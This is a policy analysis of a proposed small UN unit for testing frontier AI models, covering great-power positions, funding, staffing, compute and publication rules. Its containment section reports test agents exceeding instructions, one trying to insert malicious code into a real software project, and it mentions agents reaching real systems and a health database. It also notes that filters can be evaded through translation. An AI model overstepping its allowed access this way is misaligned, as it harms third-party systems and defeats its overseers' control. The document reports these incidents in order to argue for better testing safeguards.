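*China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Reuters report that representatives of the two Chinese developers would brief the Council. However, Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting names four invited speakers, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue, and none from a Chinese company. The Council therefore heard what two American laboratories wanted from international testing but nothing comparable from a Chinese one.

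The Chinese laboratory Moonshot makes Kimi, the leading family of open-weight models. A developer that intends to publish its weights has little reason to worry about their theft, so the UN might find Chinese laboratories easier to work with than American ones. But if the American companies did not take part, the unit would publish mostly about the faults of Chinese models, and the Chinese government would soon question its support for the unit.

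The American companies have asked for common standards that would bind their competitors too. Accascina's unit would not bind them, because laboratories could decline the UN's invitation. A laboratory that delayed a release for testing would lose time to rivals that did not. Altman and Amodei may sincerely want international oversight and still see little point in going first.

### The United States

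For more than a year, American officials have consistently objected to UN authority over AI. On 24 September 2025 President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to The National Interest's *Kratsios On AI*. He rejected both centralised control and global governance by international bodies. Five months later the United States voted against appointing the Panel's members.

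President Trump repeated the position at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI and was ahead of China "by a lot". He also said he would not stifle the growth of AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution. At the Security Council the next day, Kratsios said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

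Accascina hopes to win governments over by starting small, but Kratsios used the word "drift" to object to exactly this kind of gradual growth. An American official who read the PassBlue essay would find Accascina's larger ambitions for UN authority just before the voluntary testing unit he proposes in the last paragraph.

Kratsios left some room for a limited UN role. He said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, Associated Press). He also said the United States wanted its "allies and partners" to share the benefits. The administration does not object to testing itself, since it has expanded CAISI's agreements and let a British institute examine American models. It might tolerate a UN unit that only published test methods, or one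 that tested models already on sale.

Access before release is much harder to imagine. The United States trusts AISI partly because Britain is a close ally, whereas the UN also has to serve Iran and North Korea. The US government could probably keep a company from signing with the UN with just an informal request. In June, OpenAI limited a launch because the government asked it to.

No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the Assembly could create the unit over American objections, as it did when it appointed the Panel. But the unit would then lack access to unreleased American models. If Washington responded by withholding money, the unit might also lack computers.

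### China

China has been warmer towards the UN. In September 2025 its deputy foreign minister called the resolution that created the Panel and the Global Dialogue a significant step forward and praised Guterres's efforts (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). A year later, ambassador Fu Cong called at the Security Council for solidarity, equal attention to development and security, and AI that benefits humanity, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The Center on International Cooperation says the American and Chinese answers come from opposite positions.

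Beijing's support for the UN as a place to negotiate does not commit it to admitting UN testers. Fu's reported remarks contain no offer of access to a Chinese laboratory, and Chinese diplomats have also emphasised capacity-building, which is demand-side work. China risks little by supporting the UN for now, because the United States would almost certainly refuse any arrangement that opened laboratories in both countries. If Washington changed its mind, Beijing would have to show whether its support extended to opening its own laboratories.

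Since 2023 the Chinese government has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public in China, though these checks mostly concern what a chatbot may say. On 14 September 2026 it released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which, as Zhang notes, revises its classification of risks and recommends countermeasures. China therefore has officials who could compare methods with a UN unit, but they, like American officials, would have their own reasons to keep control of the testing.

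China has promoted its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, warning that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and it launched a year later. Li's warning resembles Accascina's complaint about Washington, but Li called for wider access to AI and more coordination of rules, whereas Accascina wants independent technical staff to examine what laboratories make.

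The new organisation could help the UN if it persuaded Chinese companies to accept common tests. It could also divide testing between one set of standards for countries close to Beijing and another for American allies. An organisation founded by China would have almost no chance of getting testers into American laboratories, so it could not replace the multilateral body Accascina proposes.

### What other governments want

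Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation, citing a UN count. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. The UN summarised the main concerns as control, accountability and fair access.

The count measures attention to AI, not support for an inspectorate. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine, for example, warned about AI deciding what happens on the battlefield, which a UN evaluation unit with the Panel's remit could not address. The total includes both a government that wants cheaper computing power and one that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

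France and Britain came closest to supporting supply-side work. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared the moment with the start of the atomic age and said the international community must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. He wanted countries to write common rules within the UN, with stronger supervision. British foreign secretary Ed Miliband said the companies themselves were warning that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and seek a single set of global standards.

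Miliband's plan shows how Britain could back common tests without going through the UN. The G20 includes the United States and China and is easier to manage than 193 countries. But Peru is not a member. If the G20 agreed on standards, Peru might benefit from safer models but would have no say over which dangers the testers examined.

Russia, which also has a veto in the Security Council, was cautious for different reasons. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, said that people must keep control of AI but that each state should set its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be consensual, inclusive and between governments. That would rule out a UN unit that made private agreements with laboratories and published results no government had approved.

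On the day of the Council's meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia's own safety institute and close ties to Washington did not prevent this. Governments that would never ask for an IAEA for AI may want at least a right to know when an AI agent gets into their systems.

### The agreement between Trump and Xi

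President Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit that same week. On 26 September, the day after it ended, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Roytburg wrote on 24 September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), that the two countries had just held the first round, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

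ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls the one-page Chinese statement light on details. The statement does not explain what counts as an incident, who must report one, or how quickly. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. That is slightly more specific, but it leaves each government to decide which incidents qualify.

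Under the agreement, Washington might treat the break-in at Hugging Face as a domestic crime and tell Beijing nothing, because the Chinese government was not the victim, although the agents' behaviour would interest anyone training similar ones. The channel would presumably apply if an American agent got into a Chinese hospital's systems, but neither government would have to tell Canberra if one got into an Australian health database, as has happened. Bengio had asked the Security Council that week for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, both of which would have helped the two governments.

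The agreement can look like the small first steps that preceded nuclear inspections. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union also began with cooperation that did not require them to trust each other. The nearest precedent for the incident channel is the hotline they set up in June 1963, the year their views on safeguards began to converge. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability between the United States and China more durable. Officials who have to report incidents to each other will also need shared definitions, which other countries could later adopt.

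The less hopeful reading is that the two powers prefer to deal with each other without the UN. In September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected global regulation, and within three days he had an understanding with Xi. The announcement gives other countries no role and does not provide for sharing information with the UN. Eisenhower, by contrast, took his plan for an atomic agency to the General Assembly and invited other countries to join.

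For now, the second reading fits the evidence better. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has agreed to let anyone inspect a laboratory. A hotline is useful because it works between governments that keep their secrets. It also depends on good relations between the countries' leaders, and the same summit extended their trade truce by only two months.

Bilateral talks might still lead to a wider agreement, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But if Washington and Beijing followed that precedent, they might agree only to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and smaller states, and exempt their own laboratories. That would leave AI inspectors with very little to inspect, whereas nuclear inspectors could do valuable work despite such an exemption because many other countries had reactors.

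### The race to succeed Guterres

A Secretary-General who cared about the proposal could include the unit in the UN80 reforms, invite the laboratories, and keep asking the United States and China for access. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor.

Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, was the candidate to lead the UN who AFP reported in September wanted AI regulated like nuclear weapons. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of the AFP story, quotes her as saying that starting would not be difficult, because everyone now knows AI is a problem. She also said that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future and should cooperate instead of competing. A-Baki served several times as Ecuador's ambassador in Washington and calls herself a very good friend of Trump,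 which might have got her a hearing there. Six days later, Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the UN.

She was one of eight candidates for secretary-general in September, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, was another. A candidate needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members to win its recommendation, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). The General Assembly then appoints the secretary-general.

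The Council held its tenth secret straw poll on 30 November. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press story of 4 December, gives these results for four of the candidates:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
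| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade and development body, has enough votes but would lose if the two permanent members who oppose her used their vetoes. Nusseibeh entered the race late and has gained support. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told the Associated Press that most diplomats were now focusing on these two. A-Baki is therefore unlikely to become Secretary-General and take her proposal into the office.

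Grossi's difficulties suggest how hard it would be to create an inspectorate that both powers trust. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026) reports that analysts consider him too close to Washington for China or Russia to support. It cites a South China Morning Post report that Beijing has ruled him out and would back Grynspan. Iran accuses his agency of biased reporting on its nuclear programme. Some of this opposition concerns Grossi's own politics and his plans for UN reform, but the head of a UN body that tested American and Chinese models would face the same suspicion with every report.

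The selection process also discourages candidates from promising much about AI. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate, and the Associated Press lists AI among the subjects that divide those members. A candidate who campaigned to put UN staff in American and Chinese laboratories would risk a veto from both countries.

The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, has said the Council may have to make "contingency plans" if it cannot agree on the next secretary-general this year. Some diplomats expect that one of the current under-secretaries-general would then run the UN as a caretaker. A caretaker could keep the Panel and the Global Dialogue going, but would have little authority to ask the United States and China for what Guterres could not get from them in ten years in office.

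## What a small UN evaluation unit would need

Accascina's first step is small enough for a new Secretary-General to attempt in 2027, if one laboratory agreed and its government did not object. The unit he describes in PassBlue seems inexpensive because it would rely on the UN80 reforms and the International Computing Centre, but the UN set up both for other purposes.

### What UN80 is for

Guterres launched UN80 in March 2025. It covers savings in the UN Secretariat, a review of the mandates that governments have given the UN over eight decades, and structural changes to UN bodies, including possible mergers. Its action plan had 87 actions and introduced no new proposals, according to UN News' *UN presents UN80 Initiative Action Plan, setting coordinated path for system-wide reforms* (2025). The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Action Plan* (2025) gives the delivery period as November 2025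 to December 2026.

The initiative Accascina was relying on therefore had less than six months left when he wrote. In May, Guterres wrote in the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress Report* (2026) that reform would continue after the end of the year, but that governments and his successor would decide what came next. The next Secretary-General could still take up Accascina's idea, though probably as a new proposal.

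UN80 has mostly meant cuts for the Secretariat, although Guterres calls it a strategic strengthening of the UN rather than austerity. The Secretariat's 2026 budget had 21% fewer posts than the year before. In October Guterres told the General Assembly's budget committee that the Secretariat had lost 3,116 posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). For 2027 he proposed abolishing some senior posts and moving others to cheaper cities, mainly Nairobi. A request for a team of AI specialists would go to the same committee. Guterres also argues that reform sometimes needs investment first, which leaves a little room for a new unit.

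UN80's technology projects concern the UN's own tools, such as AI-assisted translation, shared software contracts and digital identities for more than 120,000 staff. In Accascina's terms, this is all demand-side work. Accascina has a point that a reform process is a natural time to ask what the UN lacks, and Guterres did invite governments to suggest further structural changes. By late May he had received no formal response, so no government had used the process to ask for an evaluation unit.

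### What the Computing Centre does

The UN International Computing Centre (UNICC) was established in 1971 and is based in Geneva, according to Digital Watch's *UN International Computing Centre*. It serves more than 100 UN bodies and other organisations from five locations (UNICC (2025)). These clients buy shared services from it, including cloud computing, cybersecurity, data tools and training. In 2025 UNICC announced a hub to speed up AI deployment across the UN system.

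The Centre's AI work therefore helps UN organisations use AI. Setting up a chatbot for a refugee agency takes different skills from finding out whether a new model could help someone make a virus, and the Centre does not list frontier model testing among its services. It could also have a conflict of interest, because helping clients use a company's model gives it a reason to want that model to pass. An evaluation unit there would need its own head and budget, and the managers who sell AI services should have no say over its reports.

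The Centre would be more useful for hosting and protecting the unit. It already runs a private cloud and sells cybersecurity to the rest of the UN, and a new team of evaluators would struggle to build either quickly. Accascina's choice of host is reasonable if the Centre provides the building and security and someone else provides the evaluators.

### Who could give the mandate

A Secretary-General can start a small unit without the General Assembly's approval. Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023 without first asking the Assembly to create it, and that body wrote *Governing AI for Humanity*. His successor could announce a pilot, raise voluntary money and write to the laboratories within a few months. The pilot would be fragile, because the next Secretary-General could close it just as easily, and only the Assembly can approve permanent posts in the regular budget.

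The Assembly could give the unit a firmer mandate by a majority vote, but it works slowly. Governments agreed to create the Panel in September 2024, and it first met 18 months later, in March 2026. At that pace, if governments agreed to the unit in May 2027, when the Global Dialogue meets in New York, it would open in November 2028. The Assembly's budget committee also tries to decide by consensus, which gives the United States and China more influence over money than their two votes alone would.

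Accascina's first step doesn't need a treaty, because the laboratories would be free to refuse evaluation. A treaty could oblige governments to admit evaluators, as safeguards agreements do for IAEA inspectors.

The best route is probably a pilot under the Secretary-General, followed by a vote in the Assembly once there are results. UN80 could help with that vote, because its review of mandates led to resolution 80/251, in which the Assembly set out better ways to create, review and retire them. According to the United Nations, 86% of the Secretariat's mandates contain no instructions on when to review or end them. Governments could give the unit three years and then require a new decision. That would make it harder for a weak voluntary scheme to survive because nobody had closed it.

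### Money

Britain's AISI is the most useful comparison for cost. Its research budget for 2026–27 is £60 million, according to the British science and technology department, DSIT (2026). DSIT's annual accounts report that AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 models. The budget comes to about £600,000 per technical employee, including computing and other research costs. At the same ratio, a UN unit with 15 technical staff would cost £9 million a year, or about $12 million at $1.30 to the pound. The true figure could well be higher, since a small unit needs much of the same security and legal support as a large one.

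CAISI shows that a government can do this work for less. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. But CAISI belongs to a large standards agency and can borrow experts from elsewhere in the US government, including people who work on nuclear weapons and cyber defence. The UN has far fewer such people to lend. By contrast, the IAEA's safeguards department has several hundred staff and in recent years has received more than €150 million annually from the agency's regular budget, so fifteen evaluators could not provide anything like its permanent presence.

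Guterres has proposed a UN regular budget of $3.3 billion for 2027, so $12 million would be less than 0.4% of it. AISI's whole research budget of about $78 million would be 2.4% of it, and is nearly twice the $40.8 million that Guterres proposes to cut.

The UN's main financial trouble is that members pay late or not at all. On 1 July, five days before Accascina's essay appeared, the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the UN had no cash beyond August, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). Until the Assembly changed the rule at the end of June, the UN also had to repay members unspent money they had never paid in (Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026)). In October Guterres was still warning that savings could not make up for missing payments.

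The United States is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget and China 20%, the two largest shares. At the start of July, the United States owed about $2 billion from earlier years and China owed about $430 million for 2026. A unit that cost $12 million a year and relied on the regular budget would therefore depend for much of its cash on the two governments whose companies it was meant to test.

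Voluntary contributions would avoid part of this problem. The UN already has a pooled fund for digital projects, open to five UN bodies including UNDP and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (Digital Cooperation Fund, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All*, 2026). The Computing Centre is not one of the five, so another body would have to receive the money or the fund would have to admit the Centre. A dozen governments giving $1 million each would pay for the unit for a year, but it would need pledges for several years to hire good staff. It should refuse money from AI companies.

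### Staff

UN organisations pay professional staff on a common scale benchmarked against American civil service pay, so they cannot easily pay more for scarce skills. Experienced researchers at the leading laboratories earn several times as much. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has nevertheless recruited well on public-sector pay. It says its leaders include former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British intelligence agency GCHQ.

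AISI attracts staff partly because they see unreleased models from several companies and can influence a government. A UN unit with one willing company could offer less access and less influence. It might have more success recruiting people AISI does not specialise in finding, such as a Kenyan doctor who can judge medical answers in Swahili or a Peruvian linguist who knows how people describe symptoms in Quechua. These people are also expensive to find, but the laboratories probably compete less for them.

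### Computing power

Testing a closed model need not take many computers, because the model can stay on the company's machines. Testing an open-weight model takes more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 13 chips. A set of 16, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would leave some memory free to run the model. Testing many agents at once would take several such sets, bought or rented.

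A unit with $12 million could afford this, and it would help members that have nothing similar. Camelli and de Mooij, citing the International Telecommunication Union, report that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub.

### Containing the models

An evaluator's tests can create the danger they are meant to detect. In July 2026, an agent under test at the AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond their instructions in 10 of the test's 122 runs.

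AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access so that it could download tools, and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. The agent did not break out of AISI's secure environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed by permitted means. The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test itself, and AISI noticed the behaviour only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

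The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since decided that evaluators must justify internet access each time, and it is adding live monitoring that can block an agent. On 1 October it published an update on these changes and the remaining work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three other incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real computer systems because of a faulty setting in another outside evaluator's test environment.

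A UN unit would have fewer people to prevent such mistakes. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes at least five employees, allowing for holidays and illness, or a third of a technical staff of 15. The unit could run agents only during office hours, or pay the Computing Centre's security team to watch at night. In its first year, it would be wiser still to test how the model answers questions and let AISI test agents that have internet access.

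The UN's legal immunity could make it harder for victims of an accident to get compensation. If a British government test damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could try suing the government, but the UN is immune from lawsuits in national courts unless it waives that immunity. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, American courts dismissed a case by victims on these grounds. Before running any agent that could reach the outside world, the unit should have insurance and a way to pay claims, and it should promise to tell victims quickly.

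### Publishing results and keeping secrets

AISI can give its government a full report and the public a shorter one. A UN unit would serve 193 governments, including several that are hostile to each other, so anything it sent to all of them would effectively be public. It could not safely circulate a confidential annex explaining how testers had defeated a model's protections. It would have to give those details to the company alone and tell everyone else that the testers had succeeded, how long they took and whether the company had fixed the weakness.

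The company and the unit should agree on the rules before testing begins. For example, the company could have 30 days to correct errors and point out trade secrets, but no right to stop publication. The unit would publish on a fixed date even if the company withdrew, and would disclose the withdrawal. Otherwise, a company could leave when the results looked bad without the public ever knowing. The drawback is that fewer companies would sign an agreement with this rule.

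AISI's agreements cannot simply pass to the UN, because the companies made them with the British government. The UN would need a new contract with each company, covering the UN's immunities, the nationality of the evaluators and the destruction of records afterwards. Under the 1946 convention on UN immunities, national police may not search the organization's premises or seize its files. A company worried about another government getting hold of its test results might value that protection.

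### A plausible first year

Suppose the new Secretary-General announces a pilot in February 2027 and several governments pay for it. By the summer, one American company agrees to provide a model four weeks before release, and the US government allows this. The unit decides to test the model's medical advice in English, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Quechua, because AISI and CAISI already cover cyberattacks and biological weapons much better than the unit could.

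Doctors write 200 questions, and translators who know local medical terms prepare them in all six languages. The evaluators ask each question five times in each language, since a model's answers may vary, and collect 6,000 answers. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on every answer, grading takes 1,000 hours. Fourteen clinicians could finish in two weeks, leaving the company some time to respond before the release.

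Suppose the model gives unsafe advice on 10% of the questions in English and 20% in Quechua, counting a question as failed if most of its answers are unsafe. The margin of error on the difference, treating the two sets of questions as independent samples, is roughly:

*1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points*

The 10-point gap is larger than the margin, so the unit could report that the model is probably worse in Quechua. It could not draw that conclusion about a language with a 13% failure rate. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions and about 4,000 hours of grading.

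The unit sends its findings to the company, which improves the Quechua answers or adds a warning. Every UN member gets the same report on the day of the release. Peru's health ministry learns something it would not have learned from any British or American test, early enough to affect what it buys. The unit publishes half the questions so that the ministry can try them on other models, and keeps the rest secret so that companies cannot train on them.

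Tests in many languages could also find weaknesses that matter everywhere. If a model's filters blocked a dangerous request in English but missed it in Swahili, an attacker anywhere could get past them by translating the request. AISI and the company would want to know about such gaps, so the unit could offer its findings in return for their help.

This would be worth $12 million to many governments, but it is a different benefit from the one Accascina promises. AISI and CAISI mainly test for dangerous abilities. Peru could not learn from a report on medical advice whether the model could help someone attack its power grid. The unit would know nothing about the company's internal models or training runs. If a Peruvian hospital connected the model to patient records, the hospital would have to test that system itself.

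The report would also go out of date quickly. If the company released a new version four months later, the ministry would have to guess whether the Quechua results still applied. Rivals that had declined the invitation would have no unfavorable results published. The pilot would be a useful way to find out whether a second company would join because buyers had started asking for a report, or whether the first would decide that volunteering had been a mistake.

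### Seats in the national institutes

Governments could get some of the same benefits by sending people to the institutes that already test models. Kenya, Brazil or Indonesia could lend AISI an expert for a year or two and keep paying the salary. If each expert cost $250,000 a year, including travel and housing, ten would cost $2.5 million, about a fifth of the estimate for a UN unit. They would use AISI's computers, containment and agreements with companies, and could start work much sooner than a UN unit. AISI might welcome the help, since its research budget is down 13%.

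The UN could organise for countries to send people to AISI more easily than it could test models. Under UN80 it is developing a catalogue through which governments can request experts from across the UN system. People returning from AISI could be listed there and advise countries that had sent nobody. Some could start institutes at home, and if the UN later opened its own unit, they would be obvious candidates for it.

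A serious weakness of secondment is that the expert works under the host's rules. A Kenyan expert at AISI would probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement and could not tell the Kenyan government what a test had found. Companies might refuse to let foreign staff see unreleased models, and an American export order like the one in June could suddenly cut off their access. Britain would choose which countries to invite, and it seems very unlikely to invite Iran or Russia. CAISI would be even harder to open to foreign experts because it does some of its work in classified settings.

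Other governments would gain more from a say in which tests AISI runs than from a desk there. AISI could reserve 5% of its research budget, or £3 million, for tests that other governments request, and publish the results. Peru could then request a test of its medical questions in Quechua without sending anyone to London. This would cost a third as much as a 15-person UN unit and would rely on an institute that has already learned from one bad accident. But Peru would still be asking Britain for a favour, which a later British government could withdraw. Peru would have a vote on a UN unit's mandate, though it might wait much longer for a model to test.
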